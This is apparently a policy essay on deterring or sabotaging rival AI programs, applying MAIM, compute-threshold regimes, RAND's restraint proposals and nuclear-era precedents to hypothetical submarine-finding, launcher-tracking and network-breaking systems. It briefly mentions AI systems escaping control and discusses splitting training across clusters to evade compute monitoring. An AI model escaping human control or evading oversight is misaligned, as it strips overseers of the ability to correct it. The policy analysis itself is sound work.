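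The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on an American data center could therefore risk nuclear retaliation, and China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could exploit this by promising massive retaliation, hardening its projects, and making their progress hard for outsiders to judge, though they admit that this would also be risky.

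Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a threat can deter without a precise red line. But if a vague threat of nuclear retaliation keeps foreign hackers out of the American power grid, it may also keep them out of American AI projects. One defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, calls it plausible but destabilizing for a state to protect its projects by threatening all-out retaliation. Covert sabotage would reduce the risk of retaliation, whether the target is a narrow program or superintelligence, but it gives no warning.

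The danger of retaliation matters more when the saboteur has less at stake. Governments might risk war to prevent permanent subjugation, but fewer would risk it to prevent a rival from becoming better at hacking. Britain could have reason to take the risk over a given project, while Russia could more easily wait.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. When they wrote, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could probably steal American models. The same commenter replies that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. That reply doesn't apply to narrow programs, since an AI built to find submarines doesn't design a better version of itself.

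Even so, the original objection is weaker against A and B. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence might protect itself by building one too, but a state whose submarines can be found cannot hide them by finding the rival's. If both sides had A, each would have a reason to fire before it lost its own submarines. Catching up would help more with Program C, which can find and repair flaws in its owner's networks. Theft might help with all three. For example, a state could use a stolen copy of A to learn which sounds give its own submarines away.

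### Knowing when to act

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that rivals could make because of what they can and cannot observe. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing until China was too far ahead to stop.

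Arnold's main complaint is that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips, data centers and total computing power are relatively easy to observe, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior American policymakers said it surprised them. A small program like A may have almost nothing to observe except the features that Arnold thinks governments neglect.

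He also expects speed to cause trouble. If a breakthrough could arrive before intelligence agencies understood it, a frightened government might attack on poor evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is about how long recursion would take, so it doesn't apply to A or B. But the fear of an overnight leap also comes mostly from recursion. A's progress would depend partly on recordings made at sea in different seasons, which no algorithm can speed up.

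A narrow program can still surprise its rivals if most of the work happens before anyone considers it dangerous. Barnett and Scher call the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI its *breakout time*. Deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect the advance and respond within that time. Barnett and Scher warn that rivals may have little notice if a dangerous ability needs only a little more training on an existing model. This is most worrying for C, because a general model that already writes good software would be a natural starting point.

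Arnold's other two problems concern spying itself. Monitoring many laboratories, some with several sites, would strain an intelligence service, and a spy with enough access to judge a project's progress could also steal from it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors will eventually help when AI development becomes less centralized, but Arnold points out that those tools do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that poor visibility endangers any AI race. That may show that MAIM doesn't create the danger, but it doesn't show that a state could see rivals' projects well enough to deter them.

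### The conditions applied to A, B and C

The table below shows whether each condition is easier or harder to meet for the narrow programs than for a superintelligence project. The entries are judgments based on what the programs would need.

| Condition | A: finds missile submarines | B: tracks missile launchers | C: breaks into networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No unwanted action without crossing the line | Easier: the owner cannot threaten the fleet without locating most of it | Easier, for the same reason | Harder: a tool for repairing flaws has nearly the same abilities |
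| 2. The line can be monitored | Harder: accuracy improves in secret, on a navy's computers | Harder: satellites are visible, but tracking accuracy is not | Harder: it can run on ordinary commercial computers |
| 3. The line can be communicated | Easier: "do not track our missile submarines" is plain | Mixed: the same system follows ordinary army trucks | Mixed: a forbidden target is easy to name, a forbidden skill level is not |
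| 4. The threat is within the state's ability | Harder: little computing, isolated networks, backup copies | Mixed: satellites and data links are exposed, the software less so | Mixed: a large training run is exposed, finished copies are not |
| 5. The state is willing to act | Depends on the victim: likely for Britain, less so for Russia | Depends on how many of its missiles are on trucks | Harder, unless C can reach nuclear command networks |
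| 6. The cost outweighs the gain | Mixed: the gain is less than world dominance, but a navy with sensors pays little extra | Mixed: the equipment is expensive, but useful in any war | Harder: it is useful every day for spying and defense |
| 7. The builder weighs costs and benefits | Easier: a ministry decides, with less at stake | Easier, for the same reasons | Similar: private companies may do much of the work |

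The hardest part of MAIM is defining what is forbidden, and this is where narrow programs have the greatest advantage. People disagree about what counts as superintelligence, but every navy knows what it means to lose its secrecy. The cyber program is less clear-cut, though Barnett and Scher suggest that training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability could serve as a red line, and Hendrycks and colleagues include highly sophisticated cyberattack in an appendix on critical capabilities. But a company could cross such a line by accident while trying to build a better programming assistant.

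A limit on a specific narrow capability is clearer, but it is harder to see whether a rival has crossed it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how arms inspectors handled a similar difficulty. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable physical measurement reveals what an AI system can do. An inspector who found a sonar model on a naval computer could not tell from the hardware whether the model located one submarine in ten or nine in ten.

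A state could avoid some of this by forbidding specific uses of military AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that such uses are easier to deter than the development of a future superintelligence. She compares this to cyber conflict, where great powers have failed to deter one another from developing and using malicious tools in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks. Britain, for example, would warn a rival not to shadow British missile submarines or enter the networks that carry British nuclear orders, without trying to stop the rival's research.

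Such a warning is easier to understand and justify, but it gives up the main advantage of sabotage, that it works before the dangerous system exists. By the time A's owner starts shadowing every British boat, A works, and Britain would have to cut A's data links in a crisis or threaten punishment. An owner that kept its map secret until the day of the attack would cross the line with almost no warning. Lonergan's approach therefore suits C best. An intrusion into a nuclear command network is a specific act that Britain might discover well before a war, whereas A's owner could do all the dangerous work without touching anything British.

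### Limits on chips and computing

Abecassis proposes drawing the red line much earlier. States would monitor the factories that make advanced chips and the data centers that house them, rather than try to judge how capable a rival's AI has become, and would act before anyone could train a dangerous model. Few companies can make the chips, and large data centers are hard to hide. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

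Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work out such limits in detail. They measure training in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members could disrupt a superintelligence project if other pressure failed, so the plan still needs some of the threats that MAIM relies on, but it would give members a measurable limit for inspectors to check.

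This is a serious improvement on waiting for recursion in the case of superintelligence, but it may do nothing about A. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of data. A sonar model with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion short samples of sound, would need about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than a tenth of the amount that triggers monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do this in a little over a day. These sizes are illustrative, but training A could take more than ten times as many operations and still need no approval.

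B would do much of its computing after training, because it would compare new satellite images all day. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a version of the same regime that would let states keep using existing systems, because the aim is to stop them from training more dangerous ones. Under that version, B's owner could keep the system running, though it might have to keep the computers in a monitored building, so a rival would at least know where they were.

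The limits would affect C more, since the best hacking system may need a very large general model. But its builder might start from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One percent of that is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval but is below the 10²⁴ threshold for the ban.

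A builder that needed more computing power could split the training across many linked clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a simulator based on published experiments to estimate what such a network could train. It estimates that 101 clusters would match the computing used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. At an ordinary internet speed of 100 megabits per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single data center. These are simulated results, and a real builder would also have to hide its purchases and data traffic. Still, tripling the cost would not deter a government that badly wanted the result.

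The limits also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a system that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about two years, and at the fast rate in about seven months. States could lower the limit, but *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that limits strict enough to block harmful small models would significantly disrupt ordinary work. The ordinary work it examines includes predicting protein structures, recognizing objects for self-driving cars and filtering spam.

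A military program would have further protection. Barnett expects that states may refuse to let others track the chips in sensitive military data centers, where A and B would probably run. He would also like the rules to permit some training in narrow, safe domains. A submarine-finder is narrow, and it is safe in the sense that it won't grow into a superintelligence, so there is little reason to forbid it under a rule meant to prevent superintelligence. To show that it qualified for such an exemption, a navy might have to let a rival's inspectors see its training data, including sonar recordings it would be very reluctant to reveal.

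## The case for restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI program could also let the rival finish it and work on making the result less dangerous. Several researchers at RAND recommend this for AGI. They want governments to avoid preventive attacks on each other's AI projects and instead build defenses, which would still be useful if a rival behaved badly.

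### RAND's objections to threatened sabotage

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (March 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized MAIM as both unstable and coercive. Nobody can say exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, so each side would search the other's projects for warning signs and might attack over a false one. Rehman and colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

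Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by requiring both sides to stay ready to strike first, which second-strike forces had made pointless. He also restates two practical objections from the earlier critique. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. And a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack.

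These practical objections to sabotage are weaker when the target is a narrow program. Program A, the submarine-finder, might run at only two or three naval sites, so an attacker would have to find the right sites but wouldn't have to hit hundreds of them. A also can't protect itself, although Program C, the network-breaker, could find and repair the flaws a saboteur hoped to use. The danger of a false alarm, however, is at least as great, because a navy would improve A in secret.

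### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country an absolute lead. Much of the danger along the way would come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, and bombing a rival's data centers would do little about any of them.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States could write the promise into its doctrine, be more open about its military posture, and refrain from using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The two governments could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to make a biological weapon. American intelligence agencies would track which AI abilities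 were advancing fastest, and the country would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.

The plan relies mostly on resilience. The United States would conceal, disperse and guard its AI facilities so that nobody could destroy them in one attack. It would also protect power grids and other infrastructure, improve cybersecurity everywhere, train the population, and practice running essential services with damaged equipment. Mazarr uses "restraint" to mean not attacking first, and he still wants the victim of an attack to be able to retaliate in many ways.

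Mazarr admits that governments act on what they believe, so a sudden and obvious threshold could still frighten one into attacking. His forecast is less comforting about A than about superintelligence. If AI advances unevenly, submarine detection could leap ahead while most other fields moved slowly, and Britain would lose its deterrent even though no country had an overall lead. For A and B, his case for restraint depends heavily on his doubt that AI will produce weapons able to disarm a country.

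### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating, which only a country with a second-strike force can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on that history. It proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Developing counters suits narrow programs well, since an AI system that finds submarines is a military capability whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

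According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller's proposals include a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for destabilizing uses of AI. They would also harden and disperse facilities and protect key staff. The reviewer doubts their claim that all this would be cheap, and doubts that new agencies would make the government act faster. China might also see the hardening as preparation to break away and dominate.

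The reviewer also finds that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves. They think MAIM's supporters are wrong to assume that a government can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but their own strategy requires a government to notice dangerous applications early enough to counter them. However, a government can start on defenses with much weaker evidence than it would need for sabotage, because a mistake does less harm. If Britain wrongly believes that a rival has A, buying decoys for its submarines would waste money, but wrecking a naval computing center would be an attack on a country that had done nothing to it.

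Resilience can mean protecting the AI program or protecting whatever the program threatens. Mueller mostly considers the builder's side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A builder who wants to avoid a preventive attack can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward the potential attacker, for instance by sharing technology. He notes that threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because the victim may never learn who was responsible. If a navy spread A across several hidden sites, sabotage would be harder, but no one's submarines would be safer. Resilience reassures both sides only if the threatened country can protect its submarines too.

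### Protecting, countering or bargaining

A country threatened by a narrow program has roughly three peaceful options: protect the asset at risk, deploy something that defeats the program, or offer to limit its own conduct if the rival does the same. Britain could respond to A with the countermeasures already mentioned, and it could also negotiate a ban on shadowing missile submarines. A country that feared B, the launcher-tracker, could move its trucks more often, use decoys, or bargain over where and when satellites may watch.

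These options compete most directly with sabotage in the case of C. Suppose a government's hackers discover a flaw in software that runs both the rival's data center and the government's own hospitals. They can keep the flaw secret and use it to ruin C's training, or they can tell the software's maker, who will issue a patch that fixes it everywhere, including in the rival's data center. They can't do both for long. Exploiting flaws and fixing them also require the same scarce experts.

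Patching works against C no matter who owns it. A patch that keeps out the rival also keeps out criminals with a stolen copy, while sabotage delays only one project. But patching has to be very thorough. Suppose C has found 30 flaws in a widely used program, and the defenders, searching independently, have repaired 80 percent of all the flaws in it. On average, C could still use six of its 30, and it might need only one. Old equipment in power and water systems, where an attack could do the most harm, also gets repairs late or never.

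Segmentation helps protect that equipment by dividing a network into parts with guarded connections, so that an intruder in a water company's office computers cannot easily reach the pumps. If C has an 80 percent chance of passing each barrier, its chance of passing five independent ones is about 33 percent (0.8^5). But if C can try ten separate routes like this unnoticed, its chance of getting through at least once is about 98 percent. Segmentation therefore needs operators who notice failed attempts and cut the connections in time. It also needs barriers of different designs, because one flaw could open five copies of the same firewall.

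Some intrusions would still succeed, so recovery matters too. However C got in, a utility with spare transformers could restore power much sooner than one that had to order them after the attack.

A threatened government could also use AI to find flaws in its own networks. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects a leap in the ability to attack networks to bring a similar leap in defense. He thinks the net effect is unclear if both sides have the technology, but if only one side has it, that side could gain a large military advantage, at least for a while. He therefore thinks redundant communications and secure control systems should be a priority even with current technology. But an AI system good enough to find every flaw in a country's own networks would look very much like C to a rival.

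Defense still seems the better first choice against C. It protects against more attackers, is useful even without a crisis, and does not require attacking anyone. Other RAND work suggests that it could also bring a competitive advantage, because a country that copes well with AI accidents and attacks might overtake one that reached advanced AI first. The main exceptions are networks whose failure would be catastrophic and that nobody can secure in time, such as an old system for relaying the order to retaliate.

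### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and shifted the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

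At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower wording, a president who personally decides whether to launch may still rely on a warning or map that an AI system produced.

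Donald Trump's administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. Mythos is a general AI model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and it has some of the abilities imagined for C. Officials in both capitals responded by exploring an emergency channel.

Xi visited the White House in late September. He called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments planned a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to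 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, describes how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. If a copy of C accidentally got into a foreign hospital's network, C's owner could use the channel to explain the accident before the victim retaliated, but a government that had sent C there on purpose could give the same explanation.

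On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

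Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that AI should remain under human control. No written statement from the meeting includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

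None of these understandings would stop A or B. An admiral could study A's map and order the sinking of every submarine on it without breaking a rule that humans must decide. The Shenzhen understanding is more relevant to C, which can act without human help, but a quiet intrusion to steal data might not count as a major military operation. The announcements also lack the promise Mazarr wants, that neither country will attack the other's AI projects.

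### Objections to restraint

Such a promise would be hard to verify, because skillful sabotage looks like an ordinary fault. After a failed training run, a government would have to take its rival's word that nobody had interfered. Limits on building AI would also be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by putting it on distinct hardware. This might help distinguish C from a commercial programming assistant. It would help less with A, because A is already plainly military and a rival would most want to know how accurate it is.

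Resilience needs no verification, but it may come too late. If the rival's program will be ready in *P* months, the defense in *D* months, and sabotage would delay the program by *S* months, the threatened country is exposed for about *D* − *P* − *S* months. A six-month delay made little difference in the earlier example of A, where the exposure lasted seven years. But if C will be ready in 18 months and power companies need 24 to segment their networks, the same delay would remove the exposure. So sabotage could be most valuable when a defense is nearly ready, which is a difficulty for those who reject sabotage altogether. They could reply that six months of safety is not worth the risk of retaliation, and that a victim who discovered the sabotage would be unlikely to trust a promise of restraint again.

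Critics of arms control also fear that it favors the less scrupulous side. A democracy with a free press and independent courts would find it harder to hide a forbidden program than a government that controls both. After Shenzhen, Bessent made the related argument that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials suspect that limits are meant to hold China back. Each side can therefore believe that the other would gain from a treaty, which makes one less likely but doesn't show who is right. The objection is strong against a ban on building C, because a cheat would have a weapon the honest side lacked. It is weak against patching, which protects a country whether or not its rival cheats.

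Governments could test some of this. They could release the best available hacking system into a replica of a power company's network, before and after segmentation, and record how often it reached the controls and how quickly the operators noticed. If segmentation usually kept it from the controls, and companies could segment their networks before a rival was likely to finish C, that would favor resilience. So would evidence that victims of sabotage can restore their projects from backups within weeks, or that several countries are building C at once, since a saboteur would have to stop all of them. For A, navies would need sea trials to find out whether decoys and quieter submarines would work against a detection system trained on both. If they did not, Britain would have a much stronger reason to consider sabotage.

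## When a rival's weapons program provokes a preventive attack

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree to something close to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the *commitment problem* as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival a fair deal, but it cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is strong enough to demand more. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

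### How a shift in power can lead to war

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. Today the declining state would win with a probability of 70 percent, so fighting is worth 60 to it (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to the rising state (0.3 × 100 − 10). Both would do better with a lasting division that gave the declining state 65 and the rising state 35. But the rising state is about to acquire a weapon that will cut the declining state's chance of winning to 30 percent. Fighting will then be worth 60 to the rising state, which will accept no less in a settlement. The declining state does better to fight now, which is worth 60 to it, than to wait and get at most 40.

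Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to large, fast shifts in power. In the example, the weapon takes 40 units from what the declining state could expect to win, while the two states together would save only 20 by not fighting. If the weapon cut the declining state's chance of winning only to 60 percent, the rising state could still leave its rival as much as 70, and they could avoid war. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can also compensate its rival for each small loss with concessions along the way.

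A nuclear war would be so destructive that hardly any shift in power would be worth fighting over, which is a reason to expect nuclear-armed rivals to tolerate each other's progress. A fully successful Program A, the submarine-finder, would be an exception for a country like Britain, because it could spare A's owner most of the damage from a later war while Britain would still suffer its own.

The owner of Program A could promise never to attack British submarines, but it could break that promise quickly, even after keeping it for years. Scrapping some of the attack submarines that a first strike would need, many of which satellites can count at their bases, would make the promise more believable. A navy has many other uses for attack submarines, so it would probably ask for a lot in return. The owner of Program B, the launcher-tracker, could likewise limit its fast missiles. Program C, the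 network-breaker, leaves less to bargain with because its output is already the weapon, and the owner of a superintelligence might quickly design a substitute for whatever it gave up.

### A rule for deciding whether to attack

A government that doesn't trust its rival's promises has to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of attacking. In its simplest form, an attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

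where *p* is the chance that the program is dangerous, *s* is the chance that the attack stops it, *L* is the loss that stopping it would avoid, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. (This *C* is a quantity and has nothing to do with Program C.)

Suppose Britain believes that a rival's submarine-finder has a 50 percent chance of working and would cost Britain £500 billion if it did. Covert sabotage has a 40 percent chance of stopping the project, so it is worth £100 billion (0.5 × 0.4 × 500). If its expected cost is £20 billion, including the risk of discovery, Britain gains by going ahead. Missiles might have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, which would make them worth £200 billion. But if they carried a 10 percent risk of a war costing £5,000 billion, their expected cost would be at least £500 billion. Britain should then reject missiles even if it were certain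 that the submarine-finder would work, because the benefit would still be only £400 billion.

These numbers are invented, and a real government would struggle to estimate any of them. The rule still helps show which disagreements matter. Someone who thinks Britain should use missiles in this case has to believe that the risk of war is much lower, or the loss much greater, than assumed here. More confidence about A's accuracy would not be enough.

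Cheap attacks are harder to rule out. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a government has little reason not to try an attack that costs very little, however small the chance of success. He adds that some attacks on AI targets need very little investment. In the example, bribing one of A's programmers might have a 2 percent chance of stopping the project, which would be worth £5 billion. The bribe would cost far less, so the decision would depend almost entirely on what the rival would do if it found out.

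The rule compares an attack with doing nothing, but a government usually has other options. If decoys and other defenses could remove four-fifths of the loss, *L* would fall to £100 billion and covert sabotage would only break even. *L* also depends on how likely the rival is to use its new capability. The £500 billion might reflect a 20 percent chance of a war that would cost £2,500 billion, in which case a government that considers war inevitable would put *L* at the full £2,500 billion.

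### Burdette and Demelash's study

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined this choice for AGI. Their study, written for RAND, applies a framework of variables to three scenarios in which pressure to act early could lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four key variables:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
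- how well the available preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands without fighting.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

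*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. Its abstract refers to preventive "attacks", while the working paper's abstract gives the same result but refers to preventive "war". The difference matters because sabotage could be frequent even if war is unlikely, as long as most of it is too quiet or too limited to start one.

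Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the study that experts who convince political leaders that AGI will transform the world may also be giving them a reason to attack. The study recommends making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear that hardening could alarm a rival.

### The four variables for a narrow program

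A narrow program would shift power less than AGI in most respects. Burdette and Demelash consider two beliefs most dangerous, that a rival's program will bring explosive economic growth and that it will bring a decisive military advantage. Finding submarines does not make an economy grow explosively, so the first belief would not apply. The second could remain in a case like Britain's, but it is less plausible for Program C. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever else the attacker has invented, and can resist coercion over its vital interests. If he is right, Program C could be used to do great damage to a nuclear-armed country but not to conquer it, unless it also disabled the country's nuclear weapons or blocked the orders to fire them.

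An attack on a narrow program may be more or less effective than one on an AGI project, since a narrow program may have fewer sites to hit but also fewer weaknesses. The consequences for the attacker are more predictable. A missile that hits a naval computing center is an attack on the rival's armed forces whether the computers are training an AGI or a sonar model, and the rival has much the same reasons to retaliate. A narrow program therefore reduces *L* but does little to reduce the consequences of an open attack, so a government that would consider bombing an AGI project might only consider hacking a project to build a submarine-detection model.

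The last variable, the belief that conflict is inevitable, may increase the danger. A government can say it is building AGI for medicine or economic growth, and its rivals may believe it. A system trained specifically to follow missile submarines has few peaceful uses, so the threatened country could take it as evidence that its rival is preparing for war. This evidence would be weaker if the system also hunted attack submarines, as most navies would want it to.

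The monopoly finding may apply to narrow programs too, though Burdette and Demelash studied only AGI. A navy that already has Program A knows from its own trials how well such a system works, so it need not guess whether a rival's version would be dangerous. It would also have a strong reason to stop anyone else from finding its submarines. The owner of Program C could use it against competitors. So the state most likely to attack a narrow program could be the one that built the first, rather than a frightened country that has fallen behind.

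A government that has fallen behind may prefer stealing a rival's technology to attacking the project. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States lead the way to AGI, copy the results by spying, and then try to put the technology to better use. China would then have little reason to wreck a project it was learning from. Britain might likewise prefer to steal a copy of A rather than wreck it.

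The summary of a RAND study reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could put especially strong pressure on leaders to act, but could also make them unwilling to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Britain would understand the size of the danger from A well enough but would be much less sure of its timing.

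### Attacks on nuclear programs, 1941 to 2000

Nuclear programs provide the best historical record of preventive attacks on a rival's weapons development. According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Israel's attack on Osiraq is one of the best-known examples. Fuhrmann regards such attacks as relatively rare, but finds that governments have seriously considered them a number of times.

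Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear infrastructure. Their statistical analysis found that countries were more likely to do so when they had already fought the country building the bomb, when that country was highly autocratic, or when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. They found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Governments accepted serious consequences when they believed that a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

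The estimate for previous violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Previous conflict is therefore clearly associated with more attacks or serious plans for them, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, as expected with so few cases. In 2020, Fox and colleagues obtained almost exactly the same numbers using Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

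All three predictors describe the relationship between the countries or the kind of government involved, not the weapon. Britain, for example, would worry far less about a French system for finding submarines than about a Russian one. This suggests that the same program could provoke sabotage from one country and indifference from another. An American attack on a Chinese program would meet all three conditions, because American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and the two governments disagree about Taiwan and much else. A Chinese attack on an American program would not meet the autocracy condition, because the United States is a democracy.

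There are two reasons to be careful in applying these results to AI. First, the finding covers serious consideration as well as actual attacks, and a government can consider an attack for years without carrying it out. Second, the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the attacker did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from them. A government willing to risk retaliation from Iraq might not risk it from China or the United States.

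### The American debate over China's bomb

The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would make China far more aggressive in Asia. In July 1963, while Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests, Kennedy asked him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials then studied several kinds of attack, including conventional air strikes, sabotage by secret agents, and a raid by a team from Taiwan.

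Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear program. He expected China to have only a small nuclear force for a long time and to use it cautiously, because the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger. He thought an attack would at best delay the program and would do serious political damage to the United States. On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let the Chinese test go ahead. They remained open to acting with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets again showed no interest. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

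In the decision rule, *p* was high, because hardly anyone in Washington doubted that China was building a bomb. The argument was mostly about *L* and *s*. Robert Johnson thought the loss would be bearable. The chance of success was probably lower than it looked, because American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have delayed the test at all.

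The case shows that a government can face a hostile, autocratic rival it recently fought, have military plans, and still decide to wait. It is only one case, and there may have been other reasons for the decision, such as the presidential election seven weeks away, in which Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate less likely to start a war.

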